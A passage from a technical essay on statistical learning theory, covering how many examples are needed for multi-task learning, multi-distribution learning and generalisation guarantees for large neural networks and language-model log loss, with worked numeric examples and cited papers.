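examples per task are enough. Baxter also proved a lower bound of order (d(K) + ln(1/δ)/K)/ε² for small ε and δ, so the requirement is right up to constants and a factor of ln(1/ε).

The derivation of the upper bound has a gap because it assumes that the VC dimension of the combined classifier is exactly K · d(K). If two tasks have to share one threshold, then d(2) = 0 and the formula has no complexity term, although thresholds can label the 2n inputs in 2n + 1 ways. Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, avoid this problem by using D_K, the VC dimension of the combined classifier. They show that, for fixed δ, on the order of D_K/(Kε²) examples per task are necessary and sufficient.

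The benefit is clearest when the tasks share features. Suppose a network with W adjustable weights turns each input into r features, and each task has its own linear classifier with r + 1 weights on top. Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task is of order

(1/ε²) · ((r + 1 + W/K) ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)/K)

Examples from every task help to learn the shared weights, but each task's own weights must be learned from its examples alone. With W = 100,000 and r = 50, the sum r + 1 + W/K falls from 100,051 for one task to 1,051 for a hundred and 61 for ten thousand. It never falls below 51, and each task would need examples in proportion to 51 even if the features were known in advance. With ten thousand tasks, learning the features therefore adds little to the number of examples needed per task.

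*Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates Baxter's guarantee for more general losses with explicit constants. The new bound has the same structure, plus a term of 16/ε² that does not shrink as K grows. At ε = 0.05, this term alone adds 6,400 examples per task. Baxter's bound for two-label classification has no such term.

All these guarantees concern the average loss over the tasks, so a developer who needs a guarantee for every task still needs enough examples from each task to check that task's classifier separately.

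### When sharing features saves nothing

Aliakbarpour and colleagues found exactly when sharing linear features starts to help. Each input consists of p numbers, the features are r linear combinations of them, and each task has a half-space in the space of features. If K is at most r, each task can use its own feature, so D_K = K(p + 1), the same as for K unrelated linear classifiers. If K is greater than r, D_K is of order pr + rK.

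For p = 1,000 and r = 5, the dimension or number of parameters per task is:

| Tasks K | Without sharing | With five shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 1,001 | 256 |
| 100 | 1,001 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 11 |

For more than five tasks, the last column gives six parameters for each task plus that task's share of the 5,000 shared parameters. The true dimension D_K/K is within a constant factor of this total.

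The same pattern appears outside classification. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) bounds the error of models of dynamical systems. Sharing features over K tasks divides the dominant term of this bound by √K, but leaves the error from each task's own parameters unchanged. These results concern the number of examples needed, not computing time. Learning shared features and separate classifiers together is usually a matrix factorisation problem, and *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) describes its solvability as largely open even when the features are linear.

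### Learning features from a handful of examples per task

A developer may want features for future tasks rather than good classifiers for the present ones. If present and future tasks are independent draws from one distribution over tasks, Baxter shows that on the order of W/ε² tasks are enough, up to logarithmic factors, provided each has enough examples. This number appears much larger than necessary. In an experiment that Baxter describes, features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify about 2,600 others.

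The number of examples needed per task can be very small. Suppose that, for some choice of r linear features, every task has a half-space that classifies it perfectly. Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that r + 2 examples per task are enough to learn good features, and that r + 1 are not. With r + 1 examples, a half-space can typically fit any labels whatever the features are, so the sample contains no information about which features are good.

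In the simplest case, with one feature and a threshold rule that predicts 1 when the feature is high, two examples per task are enough. If an example labelled 0 has a higher feature value than one labelled 1, no threshold can fit both, which is evidence against that feature. A single pair often won't reveal a bad feature, but over many tasks a bad feature produces more of these contradictions than a good one. The algorithm chooses the features that leave the fewest tasks with samples no classifier can fit.

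For larger r, the argument relies on a fact about half-spaces: any set of labelled points that no half-space can fit contains r + 2 or fewer points that already cannot be fitted. A large sample from a task with bad features would contain such a subset, so a random sample of r + 2 examples has some chance of hitting it. That chance may be tiny, and the number of tasks has to make up for it. The bound on the number of tasks is of order

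p r² · (c ln(1/ε)/ε)^(r+2)

for some constant c. With r = 5 and ε = 0.05, the factor (1/ε)^(r+2) alone is 1.28 billion. Using a new task's data to find a good half-space also still takes order r/ε² examples. With that many examples from every training task, Aliakbarpour and colleagues can reduce the number of tasks to order p.

### Features that few tasks use

Dividing the shared cost by K can be misleading if only some of the tasks depend on a particular feature. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, study this for K linear regression tasks that depend on the inputs only through the same r linear combinations. These combinations span an r-dimensional subspace, and the error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and the estimated subspace. They prove that the lowest achievable error is of order

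√(p/(λnK)) + √(p/(λ²n²K))

or 1 if this is larger. The number λ measures how strongly the tasks, on average, depend on the least-used direction in the subspace. (It is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of β_kβ_kᵀ, where β_k is the vector of coefficients for task k.) They prove the same rate for a type of binary classification with normally distributed inputs. Unlike the VC bounds, these results require assumptions about the distribution of the inputs.

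If m of the K tasks depend on a direction with strength 1 and the others do not use it, λ is m/K. The first term is then √(p/(mn)), so only the examples from those m tasks help to find the direction. Suppose p = 1,000, n = 10,000 and K = 100, with 99 tasks using one direction and the last task using another. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.35, compared with about 0.03 if all the tasks used the same direction. The best earlier upper bound was of order √(pK/n), which is above 1 here.

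When only one task uses the rare direction, the second term is √(pK)/n. Once K exceeds n, this term is the larger of the two, and each additional task that uses only the common direction makes the rare direction harder to find.

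## How many examples does it take to find one model that works on every source?

Suppose the weather service can maintain only one rain classifier and wants it to work at all twenty stations. Since a low average can hide a high loss at one station, the service wants the highest of the twenty population losses to be as low as possible. Let OPT be the lowest worst loss that any single classifier in H achieves:

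OPT = min over h in H of (max over k of L_k(h))

In multi-distribution learning, the goal is to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose loss on every source is at most OPT + ε. The sources need not resemble each other, and the developer can decide during learning how many examples to draw from each.

One approach is to certify every classifier on every source, giving each source an equal share of δ, and then choose the classifier with the lowest worst-source held-out loss. This takes order K(d + ln(K/δ))/ε² examples in total. For d = 1,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, that is about 8 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Finding one predictor that does well on every source takes only order (d + K)/ε² examples, up to logarithms. With the same values, that is 408,000, or 2% more than the 400,000 for a single source.

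### Where the factor of K comes from

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the problem in *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017), for the case where some classifier in H is always right. They also showed why a guarantee for every classifier needs so many examples. In their construction, each station has d inputs of its own, which have total probability 2ε. Otherwise it produces one input that all stations share. The correct label is always 0, and H contains every classifier that predicts 0 on the shared input and 1 on at most d others.

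If the sample from some station misses more than half of its d inputs, H contains a classifier that predicts 1 on exactly the missed inputs. This classifier gets every sampled example right, but its loss at that station is above ε. Ruling this out requires each station's sample to include at least half of its inputs, which takes about d/(4ε) examples per station. When no classifier is perfect, a guarantee for all of H takes on the order of dK/ε² examples in the worst case.

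However, no classifier in this example can have a loss above ε at more than one station. To do so, it would have to predict 1 on more than half of the inputs at each of two stations, but it predicts 1 on at most d inputs altogether. If three classifiers are each wrong on all d inputs of a different station, their majority vote is always right. A learner can therefore use classifiers that fail at some station, as long as it identifies where they fail and combines them with others that do well there.

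Detecting a failure takes relatively few examples because it involves only one classifier at a time. By the earlier calculation for one fixed classifier, scoring a finished classifier at all twenty stations takes 1,337 examples from each station at ε = δ = 0.05, regardless of the VC dimension.

### When some classifier is always right

If each station may have its own classifier, the method of Blum and colleagues is simple:

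1. Draw examples from an equal mixture of all the stations, and find a classifier in H that makes no mistakes on them. With order d/ε examples, up to logarithms, its average loss over the stations is at most ε/4.
2. At least half of the stations then have a loss of at most ε/2, because otherwise the average would be higher. Score the classifier on order 1/ε further examples from each station to find out which ones these are.
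3. Give those stations this classifier, and repeat with the rest.

Each round at least halves the number of stations left, so twenty stations need at most five rounds. Learning a model takes d/ε examples, and the learner draws them once per round instead of once per station.

A single predictor for all stations is harder to find, because a classifier trained for the last few stations may be poor at the first ones. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every station and train a longer series of classifiers, 57 for twenty stations. They choose the mixtures so that at each station, at least 60% of the classifiers have a loss of at most ε/6. The final predictor is a majority vote of all the classifiers. The vote can be wrong on an input from a station only if at least a sixth of these low-loss classifiers are wrong on it, so the vote's loss at each station is at most six times ε/6,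 or ε.

For K up to order d, this takes order ln²K times as many examples as learning from one source. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (2018) both reduced the factor to ln K. Chen, Zhang and Zhou also proved that a factor of ln K is unavoidable when K is at most polynomial in d.

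### When no classifier is perfect

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, solved the general problem for a finite class of M classifiers. They treat it as a game in which a learner chooses classifiers and an adversary chooses a mixture of sources that makes the learner's loss high. One example drawn from the current mixture gives the learner some information about all M classifiers at once. The adversary needs to know how one classifier does on every source, which takes K examples but does not depend on M. The total is of order

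(ln M + K ln(K/δ)) / ε²

so ln M and K are added instead of multiplied.

For an infinite class, they first replaced H with a finite set of representatives. Choosing representatives that work on every source requires another dK/ε examples, which nearly doubles the total in our case, from 408,000 to 808,000. A second method avoids this step but needs order d/ε⁴ + K/ε² examples, or about 160 million here, far more than certifying every classifier would take.

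In *Open Problem*, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) asked whether a total number of examples without either drawback was possible. Two groups independently found one the same year.

*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) starts from the method that needs order 1/ε⁴ examples. It needs that many because the losses on different sources can differ by as much as 1 in each round, and the number of rounds grows with the square of this range. Peng first runs the same method with the coarser accuracy √ε, which brings every loss to at most OPT + √ε. Raising very low losses to a floor then reduces the range to 2√ε, and the exponent falls from 4 to 3. The learner also has to discard classifiers that do badly on any large part of the mixture, because otherwise raising the low losses could make the average misleading. Using the improved method in place of the coarse one lowers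 the exponent to 8/3, then 5/2, and so on towards 2. The final bound is (d + K)/ε² times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of K/ε, but the computing time is exponential.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) removed that factor, up to logarithmic terms, in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*. Their algorithm uses H only by repeatedly finding the classifier in H with the lowest loss on weighted examples.

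### Raising the weight of difficult sources

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues gives each source a weight w_k, starting at 1/K. Each round has four steps:

1. If some source's weight has at least doubled since it last determined a sample size, draw more examples. Source k should have about m times the highest weight it has reached so far, where m is of order (d + K)/ε² up to logarithms.
2. Using all the examples from step 1 of this and earlier rounds, find the classifier in H with the lowest weighted loss, w₁L̂₁(h) + … + w_K L̂_K(h).
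3. Score this classifier on fresh examples from every source, about K times the source's highest weight so far. Call the resulting loss r_k.
4. Multiply each w_k by exp(ηr_k), where η = ε/100, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Step 4 is the Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. After T rounds, where T is of order ln(K/δ)/ε², the final predictor picks one of the T classifiers at random for each prediction. Its loss on a source is therefore the average of the T classifiers' losses on that source.

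To see why this average is low on every source, consider the weights before rescaling, with each starting at 1:

1. The weights initially add up to K. In each round, their sum is multiplied by the weighted average of exp(ηr_k). By the same inequality as in the proof of Hoeffding's bound, this is at most exp(ηr + η²/8), where r is the weighted average of the r_k.
2. Source k's own weight ends up as exp(η times the sum of its losses), which cannot exceed the sum of all the weights.
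3. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT shows that the average loss on source k is at most the average of r over the rounds, plus ln K/(ηT) + η/8.

The classifier that achieves OPT has a loss of at most OPT on every source, and therefore on every mixture. In step 2 of each round, the learner finds a classifier that is nearly as good on the current mixture, so r averages little more than OPT. The two extra terms add up to less than ε/100, which leaves room for sampling error in the scores.

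### A union bound over classifiers and mixtures

Drawing new examples for every classifier would be simpler, but it would bring back the 1/ε⁴. If the learner reuses old examples, the weights depend on them, so the guarantee has to cover every mixture that could have arisen, as it does for a reused held-out set.

For fixed weights and sample sizes, the weighted loss has an effective sample size of 1/Σ(w_k²/n_k). This is at least the smallest ratio n_k/w_k, because

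Σ(w_k²/n_k) = Σ w_k · (w_k/n_k) ≤ max(w_k/n_k)

Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the failure probability for one classifier by 2 exp(−2ε² min(n_k/w_k)). By Sauer's lemma, the number of labellings to cover is about e^d, if we ignore logarithms in the exponent. Rounding each weight to a fine grid leaves about e^K mixtures, and there are about e^K possible combinations of sample sizes. The union bound multiplies these counts, which adds their exponents, so the total failure probability is at most about

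exp(d + 2K − 2ε² min(n_k/w_k))

This is small once n_k/w_k is at least of order (d + K)/ε² for every source. (A full proof needs extra steps, such as a ghost sample, which change only constants and logarithms.)

Covering all mixtures of the K sources adds little to the number of examples needed when K is small. If we round the weights to thousandths, twenty sources have at most 1,001²⁰ mixtures, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 138. By comparison, the logarithm of the bound on the number of labellings is about 10,200 for a VC dimension of d = 1,000 and ten million examples.

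### Why the total stays small

Because the weights change, each source needs a sample large enough for the highest weight it ever reaches. If the weights were fixed, a ratio of m = n_k/w_k for every source would require only m examples in total, since the weights add up to 1. But if each of twenty stations in turn received nearly all the weight, each would need about m examples, for a total of 8.16 million, slightly more than for certifying every classifier.

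Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't happen. If the current mixture is about as difficult as any mixture can be, later classifiers also have a loss of about OPT or more on it. Its sources therefore keep gaining weight about as fast as the others, and the weights can move away from it only slowly. A source needs order 1/ε² rounds to go from a weight of 1/8 to 1/4. At most eight sources can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time, and there are only order ln(K/δ)/ε² rounds, so only order ln(K/δ) sources can ever reach a weight of 1/4.

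At lower levels too, at most order 1/p sources ever reach a weight of p, up to logarithms, although this is much harder to prove. Each level therefore adds only a logarithmic amount to the sum of the highest weights. Finding classifiers takes order (d + K)/ε² examples and scoring them takes order K/ε², again up to logarithms.

These logarithms are large. The proved bound on the sum of the highest weights is of order ln⁸(K/(δε)). For K = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, that expression is about 43 million, although the sum can never exceed 20. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would be below K only for about two trillion sources or more. The other constants are also very large. With d = 1,000, the algorithm as published draws about 280 trillion examples in its first round. Using the 1971 theorem to certify every classifier to within ε/2, which is enough to choose one within ε of OPT, takes about 3.5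 billion examples in total. The result describes how the requirement grows with d and K, but a developer with twenty stations could not use it to choose a sample size.

### How often must the developer go back for more data?

The saving depends on adaptive sampling, in which earlier results determine where the next examples come from. If the developer fixes all the sample sizes in advance, the number of examples needed in the worst case is again of order dK/ε², or dK/ε if some classifier is perfect.

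Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, asked how many rounds of sampling are necessary. In their main example, the sources differ in difficulty, and a sample from one gives no information about the others. With K = 100, one source needs about d examples, ten need d/10 each and the other 89 need d/100 each, but the developer does not know how many each source needs.

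In three rounds, the developer can take d/100 examples from every source, then d/10 from each of the eleven that turn out to need more, and finally d from the one that still needs more, for a total of about 3.1d. With only two rounds, the developer has to skip a step, for example by starting with d/10 from every source, which takes about 10d examples. With one round, the developer has to take d examples from every source, for a total of 100d.

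In general, if some classifier is perfect, the best total for r rounds is of order dK^(c/r)/ε, where c is between 1 and 2, ignoring logarithms and a term of order K/ε. About ln K rounds are therefore necessary and sufficient for the optimal total. When no classifier is perfect, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues runs for order ln(K/δ)/ε² rounds and samples in every round, because it scores every classifier on fresh examples. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao draw examples for many rounds ahead, so the developer has to sample only order √K times, up to logarithms. It is not known whether the number of times can grow only logarithmically with K and 1/ε.

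### The cost of insisting on one classifier from H

The final predictor chooses at random among the T classifiers, so each of them may do badly on some source if enough of the others do well there. A single classifier from H has to do well on every source. Zhang and colleagues prove that for ε below 1/100, there is a class H and a bounded loss function for which finding one such deterministic classifier takes order dK/ε² examples, the same order as certifying every classifier in H.

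The developer can avoid the randomness by taking a majority vote of the T classifiers, though the resulting classifier usually lies outside H. The vote is wrong only where at least half of them are wrong, so its loss on each source is at most twice their average loss there, or about 2·OPT + 2ε. This bound is useful if OPT is close to zero, but uninformative if OPT is 1/2, because it is then at least 1 and no classifier's loss can exceed 1.

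### Label noise and the cost of testing

If H contains a perfect classifier, the total number of examples needed falls from order (d + K)/ε² to order (d + K)/ε. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) asked in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* whether the same reduction is possible with a limited amount of noise. They assume that one classifier in H is the best possible for every source, and that each label disagrees with it with probability at most some constant below 1/2. Under this assumption, order d/ε examples are still enough for a single source, up to logarithmic factors.

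For K sources, they prove that the total is of order

d/ε + K · min(1/ε², d/ε)

up to logarithms, even if the developer may use a different classifier for each source. The first term is the shared cost of learning. The second is the cost of testing whether a classifier is near-optimal on each source, and there are two ways to do this:

- Score the classifier directly. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the developer has to distinguish a loss of 0.25 from one of 0.25 + ε, which takes order 1/ε² examples. Without noise, distinguishing 0 from ε takes only order 1/ε.
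- Learn a near-optimal classifier for this source alone, which takes order d/ε examples, and compare the two on the same data. Where they agree, the noise affects both equally and cancels, so the comparison itself needs only order 1/ε more examples.

Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no test needs fewer examples than the more efficient of these two. In the hard case, a classifier is near-optimal on all sources except possibly one, and the developer has to check every source to find the exception. Any learning algorithm that returns near-optimal classifiers also provides what the second kind of test needs, so learning can't take far fewer examples than testing. If d is below 1/ε, the total number of examples is of order dK/ε, and sharing data between the sources doesn't reduce it.

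For d = 1,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are:

| Goal | Order | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certify every classifier on every source | dK/ε² | 8,000,000 |
| Find one good predictor, with no assumption on the labels | (d + K)/ε² | 408,000 |
| Find good predictors under bounded label noise | d/ε + K · min(1/ε², d/ε) | 28,000 |
| Find one good predictor when some classifier is perfect | (d + K)/ε | 20,400 |

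Bounded noise reduces the part that depends on d from 400,000 to 20,000, but the part that depends on K stays at 8,000. The part that depends on K is only 400 when there is a perfect classifier. The lower bound under noise is proved only for d and 1/ε above 40 million, so the third figure only illustrates the formula. The lower bound also applies when all sources must share one predictor, but it is an open question whether the same total is then enough.

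If the developer wants to come within ε of the lowest possible loss on each source separately, and does not know those losses, the total number of examples also has to be at least of order K√d/ε. In our case this is about 12,600.

### Small losses and expensive labels

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, found a rate that connects the two extremes. Up to logarithms, order

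(d + K)(OPT + ε) / ε²

examples are enough to find one good predictor. If OPT is 0.05, the total for our example is 40,800, a tenth of the general figure.

They also studied active learning, in which unlabelled examples are unlimited and only the labels count towards the total. The learner keeps the classifiers that could still be the best and gets a label only for inputs on which they disagree. How many labels this saves depends on the disagreement coefficient θ. Roughly, among the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a fraction r of inputs, the inputs on which any two disagree make up at most a fraction θr of all inputs. For a threshold on uniformly distributed humidity, θ is at most 2, because the threshold can move by r in either direction.

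Taking the largest θ over the sources, the number of labels needed is of order θ(d + K) ln(1/ε) if ε is at least 100 times OPT. For smaller ε, it is of order

θ(d + K)(ln(1/ε) + OPT²/ε²) + K · OPT/ε²

up to further logarithms. With θ = 2 and OPT = ε = 0.05, this comes to about 8,550 labels, ignoring constants and those further logarithms. Zhang and Zhou prove that the last term is unavoidable for any learner that returns a classifier from H. It does not contain θ, so choosing which examples to label cannot reduce it.

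## Does the guarantee cover the loss of a large neural network?

The calculations so far assume classes of small VC dimension, losses between 0 and 1, and independent examples. Any of these assumptions may fail for the average log loss of a large language model on held-out text.

### The VC dimension of a trillion weights

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of earlier outputs plus a constant, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The sign of the last unit's output gives the predicted label. If we fix the architecture and let the weights vary, the resulting classifiers form a hypothesis class. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with W weights and L layers is between

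c · WL ln(W/L) and C · WL ln W

for some constants c and C. A deep network can therefore have a VC dimension far above its number of weights. The lower bound uses the same trick as the one-parameter sine class: one weight stores many labels in its binary digits, and later layers extract them, several digits at a time.

Open models reached a trillion weights in 2025. A fully connected ReLU network of that size could have 100 layers of 100,000 units each, and an explicit upper bound by Bartlett and colleagues limits its VC dimension to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Suppose the developer has n = 30 trillion examples, about the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large training set. Since 2n is 60 trillion, far below that limit, Sauer's lemma can't rule out that the class shatters all 2n points. The 1971 theorem then bounds the gap by √(16 ln 2), or about 3.3, although no gap can exceed 1. The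 bound stays vacuous up to about 8 × 10¹⁶ examples, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ examples.

A better proof would not extend the guarantee to every network of this size. An explicit construction by Bartlett and colleagues gives a ReLU network with a trillion weights and 98 layers that shatters 4.7 × 10¹⁴ points. If these points are equally likely, 30 trillion examples include at most 6.4% of them, so some choice of weights gives a held-out loss of 0 and a population loss of at least 0.93. This network is unrealistic because it has nearly a trillion inputs. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, also contain operations that ReLU networks do not, so these figures only indicate the scale.

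Counting stored bits gives a smaller bound, as it did for ten 64-bit numbers. A trillion 16-bit weights can take at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) combinations of values, and the finite-class formula gives a bound of 0.43 for 30 trillion independent examples. But neighbouring tokens are not independent. If the independent units are 30 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, the bound is 13.6, which is vacuous again.

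Now suppose the developer has saved ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training, and wants to know the 0-1 loss of each. If nobody used the held-out examples to train or design them, M is 10 and the formula requires

ln(20/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1,198.3

so 1,199 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, and 29,958 for ε = 0.01. As with a single fixed model, the number of weights makes no difference. The huge numbers above are the price of covering every network the developer could have trained.

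### Why do such networks generalise at all?

Large networks often do nearly as well on new data as on their training data. A theory of learning should explain why, but the vacuous bound does not.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The network fitted both sets of labels perfectly. After training on the correct labels, it classified about 86% of new images correctly, but after training on random labels it got only about 10% right, which is chance for ten classes. A bound on population error that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample size and the training loss has the same value in both cases. That value can't be below 0.9, because the network trained on random labels got about 90%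 of new images wrong.

One response was to restrict the class to networks that training finds, for example those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. With ten times as many training examples, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8 because the weights moved further from their starting values. These figures are for training that updated the weights after every example. The bounds were better with larger batches.

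Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that even the tightest possible restriction can fail. In a simplified version of their linear example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input consists of a signal a·y followed by 100,000 noise values. The noise values are drawn independently of the label from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/100,000, so their squares add up to about 1. There are n = 1,000 training examples, and a² is 1/2,000. One step of gradient descent from zero can give the weight vector w = Σ y_i x_i, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x.

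1. On a fresh example, y(w·x) is about na² = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from the noise. The classifier is wrong only when the noise is five standard deviations too low, so its population loss is about 3 in 10 million.
2. On a training example, the example's own noise adds about 1, which raises y(w·x) to about 1.5. The training loss is 0.
3. Now reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set. The noise term becomes −1, and y(w·x) falls to about −0.5. The classifier is almost certainly wrong on all 1,000 reversed examples.

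The noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. For almost every sample, then, training on its reversed version would have produced a classifier with a loss of 1 on the original sample and a population loss near 0. A uniform bound over all the classifiers that training can produce has to allow for a gap of nearly 1 between the two losses, even though the classifier trained on the original sample has almost no gap.

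The troublesome classifiers have a higher loss on the sample than on the population, which is the opposite of overfitting. A bound only on how far population loss exceeds sample loss would avoid them. But Nagarajan and Kolter note that nearly all existing techniques bound the difference in both directions. They prove that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which cover randomised classifiers and are usually stated in one direction, are also nearly vacuous in their examples. These examples include the linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations.

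*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats the caveat that the result does not rule out uniform convergence working when training includes explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. The result also does not contradict the classical theorem that a binary class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the theorem concerns learnability for all distributions, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

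### Replacing the network with a simpler one

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) responds by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler classifier with nearly the same population loss as the trained one. In the example above, we can get a surrogate by setting all the noise weights to zero. This gives the same classifier for every sample, one that predicts the sign of the signal, so Hoeffding's inequality for one model is enough. The trained classifier's population loss is only about 3 in 10 million higher than the surrogate's. For a real network, it is difficult to find a surrogate and prove that it is close enough.

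Compression offers a practical way to get a simpler model. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that describes every possible model in bits, such that no description is the beginning of another. A model with a description of b bits receives a share δ · 2^(−b) of the failure budget, and these shares add up to at most δ. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model at once,

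L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where L̂(h) can be the training loss. With eight million training documents, a gap of at most 0.05 requires a description of at most about 57,700 bits, or seven kilobytes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got descriptions short enough for a useful bound by training a version of GPT-2 in which only a small set of numbers could vary, and then storing those numbers coarsely. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) found that the bound on the gap shrinks as models grow, if the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of weights.

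These bounds don't refute Nagarajan and Kolter, who had asked for a bound on the unmodified trained network. A compression bound covers the compressed model, which may have a noticeably higher loss. By 2025 the two sides disagreed more about what counts as an explanation than about which theorems hold. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that compression and PAC-Bayesian bounds already account for the supposedly puzzling behaviour: training favours models with short descriptions, even though the class contains many others. That seems right, but it leaves open why training finds such models. The sharper uniform-convergence theorems of 2026 do not address this question, because they take the class and its dimension as given.

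### When the loss has no upper limit

Language models output a probability for every possible next token, and developers usually score them by log loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all those tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, a token given probability one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and there is no upper limit.

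If the loss has no upper limit, no sample size can guarantee for every distribution that held-out loss is close to population loss. Suppose a token appears once in a million tokens on average, and the model gives it a probability of e^(−1,000,000). This token adds 1 to the population loss, but a sample of 10,000 independent tokens misses it 99% of the time.

Clipping replaces every loss above some limit B with B. The guarantee then covers the clipped loss, which can be far below the true one. Smoothing changes the model instead, by mixing its probability p for each token with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

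p′ = (1 − α)p + α/V

Every p′ is now at least α/V, so the log loss's range has width ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α). For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.01, this is 16.8. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, and the guarantee covers a model that the developer could use in practice. Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the width, so at ε = δ = 0.05 the guarantee for one fixed model needs about 208,000 independent examples instead of 738.

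Lotfi and colleagues smoothed their model's predictions in this way. Their best bound on its log loss was about 12 bits per token. A bound on log loss is informative only if it is below the loss from uniform guessing, which is 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

### Counting real-valued functions

For a whole class of models with a bounded real-valued loss, we can't count labellings, because the losses on a sample can take infinitely many combinations of values. The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension by ignoring differences smaller than a scale γ. Treat each model's loss as a function f of the example. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest d for which there are d points x₁, …, x_d and levels r₁, …, r_d such that, for every way of marking the points high or low, some f in the class satisfies

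f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 where x_i is high, and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 where x_i is low.

The levels must be the same for all 2^d patterns. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, the dimension at γ = 1 equals the VC dimension.

One example is the class of all functions of humidity that take values between 0 and 1 and never decrease as humidity rises. For such a function to be high at one humidity reading and low at the next higher one, the second level must be at least γ above the first. Only 1/γ such levels fit between 0 and 1, so the dimension is 10 at γ = 0.1 and 100 at γ = 0.01. It is finite at every positive scale but grows without limit as γ shrinks.

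In October 2026, Alon and colleagues proved that for functions with values between −1 and 1 and dimension d at scale γ, order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples are enough to keep every gap below γ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the sharp rate for binary classes, with an extra error of γ. Earlier results had either this rate with an error of Cγ + ε, for some constant C above 1, or the error γ + ε with extra logarithms in the sample size. For every γ and d, they also found a class that needs this many examples when ε and δ are small.

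The γ in the error is unavoidable if we know only the dimension at scale γ. For example, the class of all functions with values between 0 and 0.09 has dimension 0 at γ = 0.1, because their values never differ by as much as 0.1. But for any sample from a continuous distribution, the class contains a function that is 0 on the sample and 0.09 everywhere else.

Knowing more about a particular class can reduce the number of examples needed. For the rising functions of humidity, the theorem requires order 1/t³ examples for a total error of t, since d is about 1/γ and γ has to be below t. But each such function is an average of threshold functions, so its gap is at most the largest gap of any threshold, and order 1/t² examples are enough.

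The theorem alone doesn't give a useful bound over all large networks. Bartlett and colleagues' upper limit also applies to the fat-shattering dimension of a network's real-valued output, so for the network with 100 layers we know only that this dimension is at most 1.9 × 10¹⁵. To get a useful bound, someone would have to show that the fat-shattering dimension of the losses is far smaller at a scale such as γ = 0.05. For a list of saved checkpoints, the finite-class formula is enough, once adjusted for the width of the loss's range.

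### How many examples are in a million tokens?

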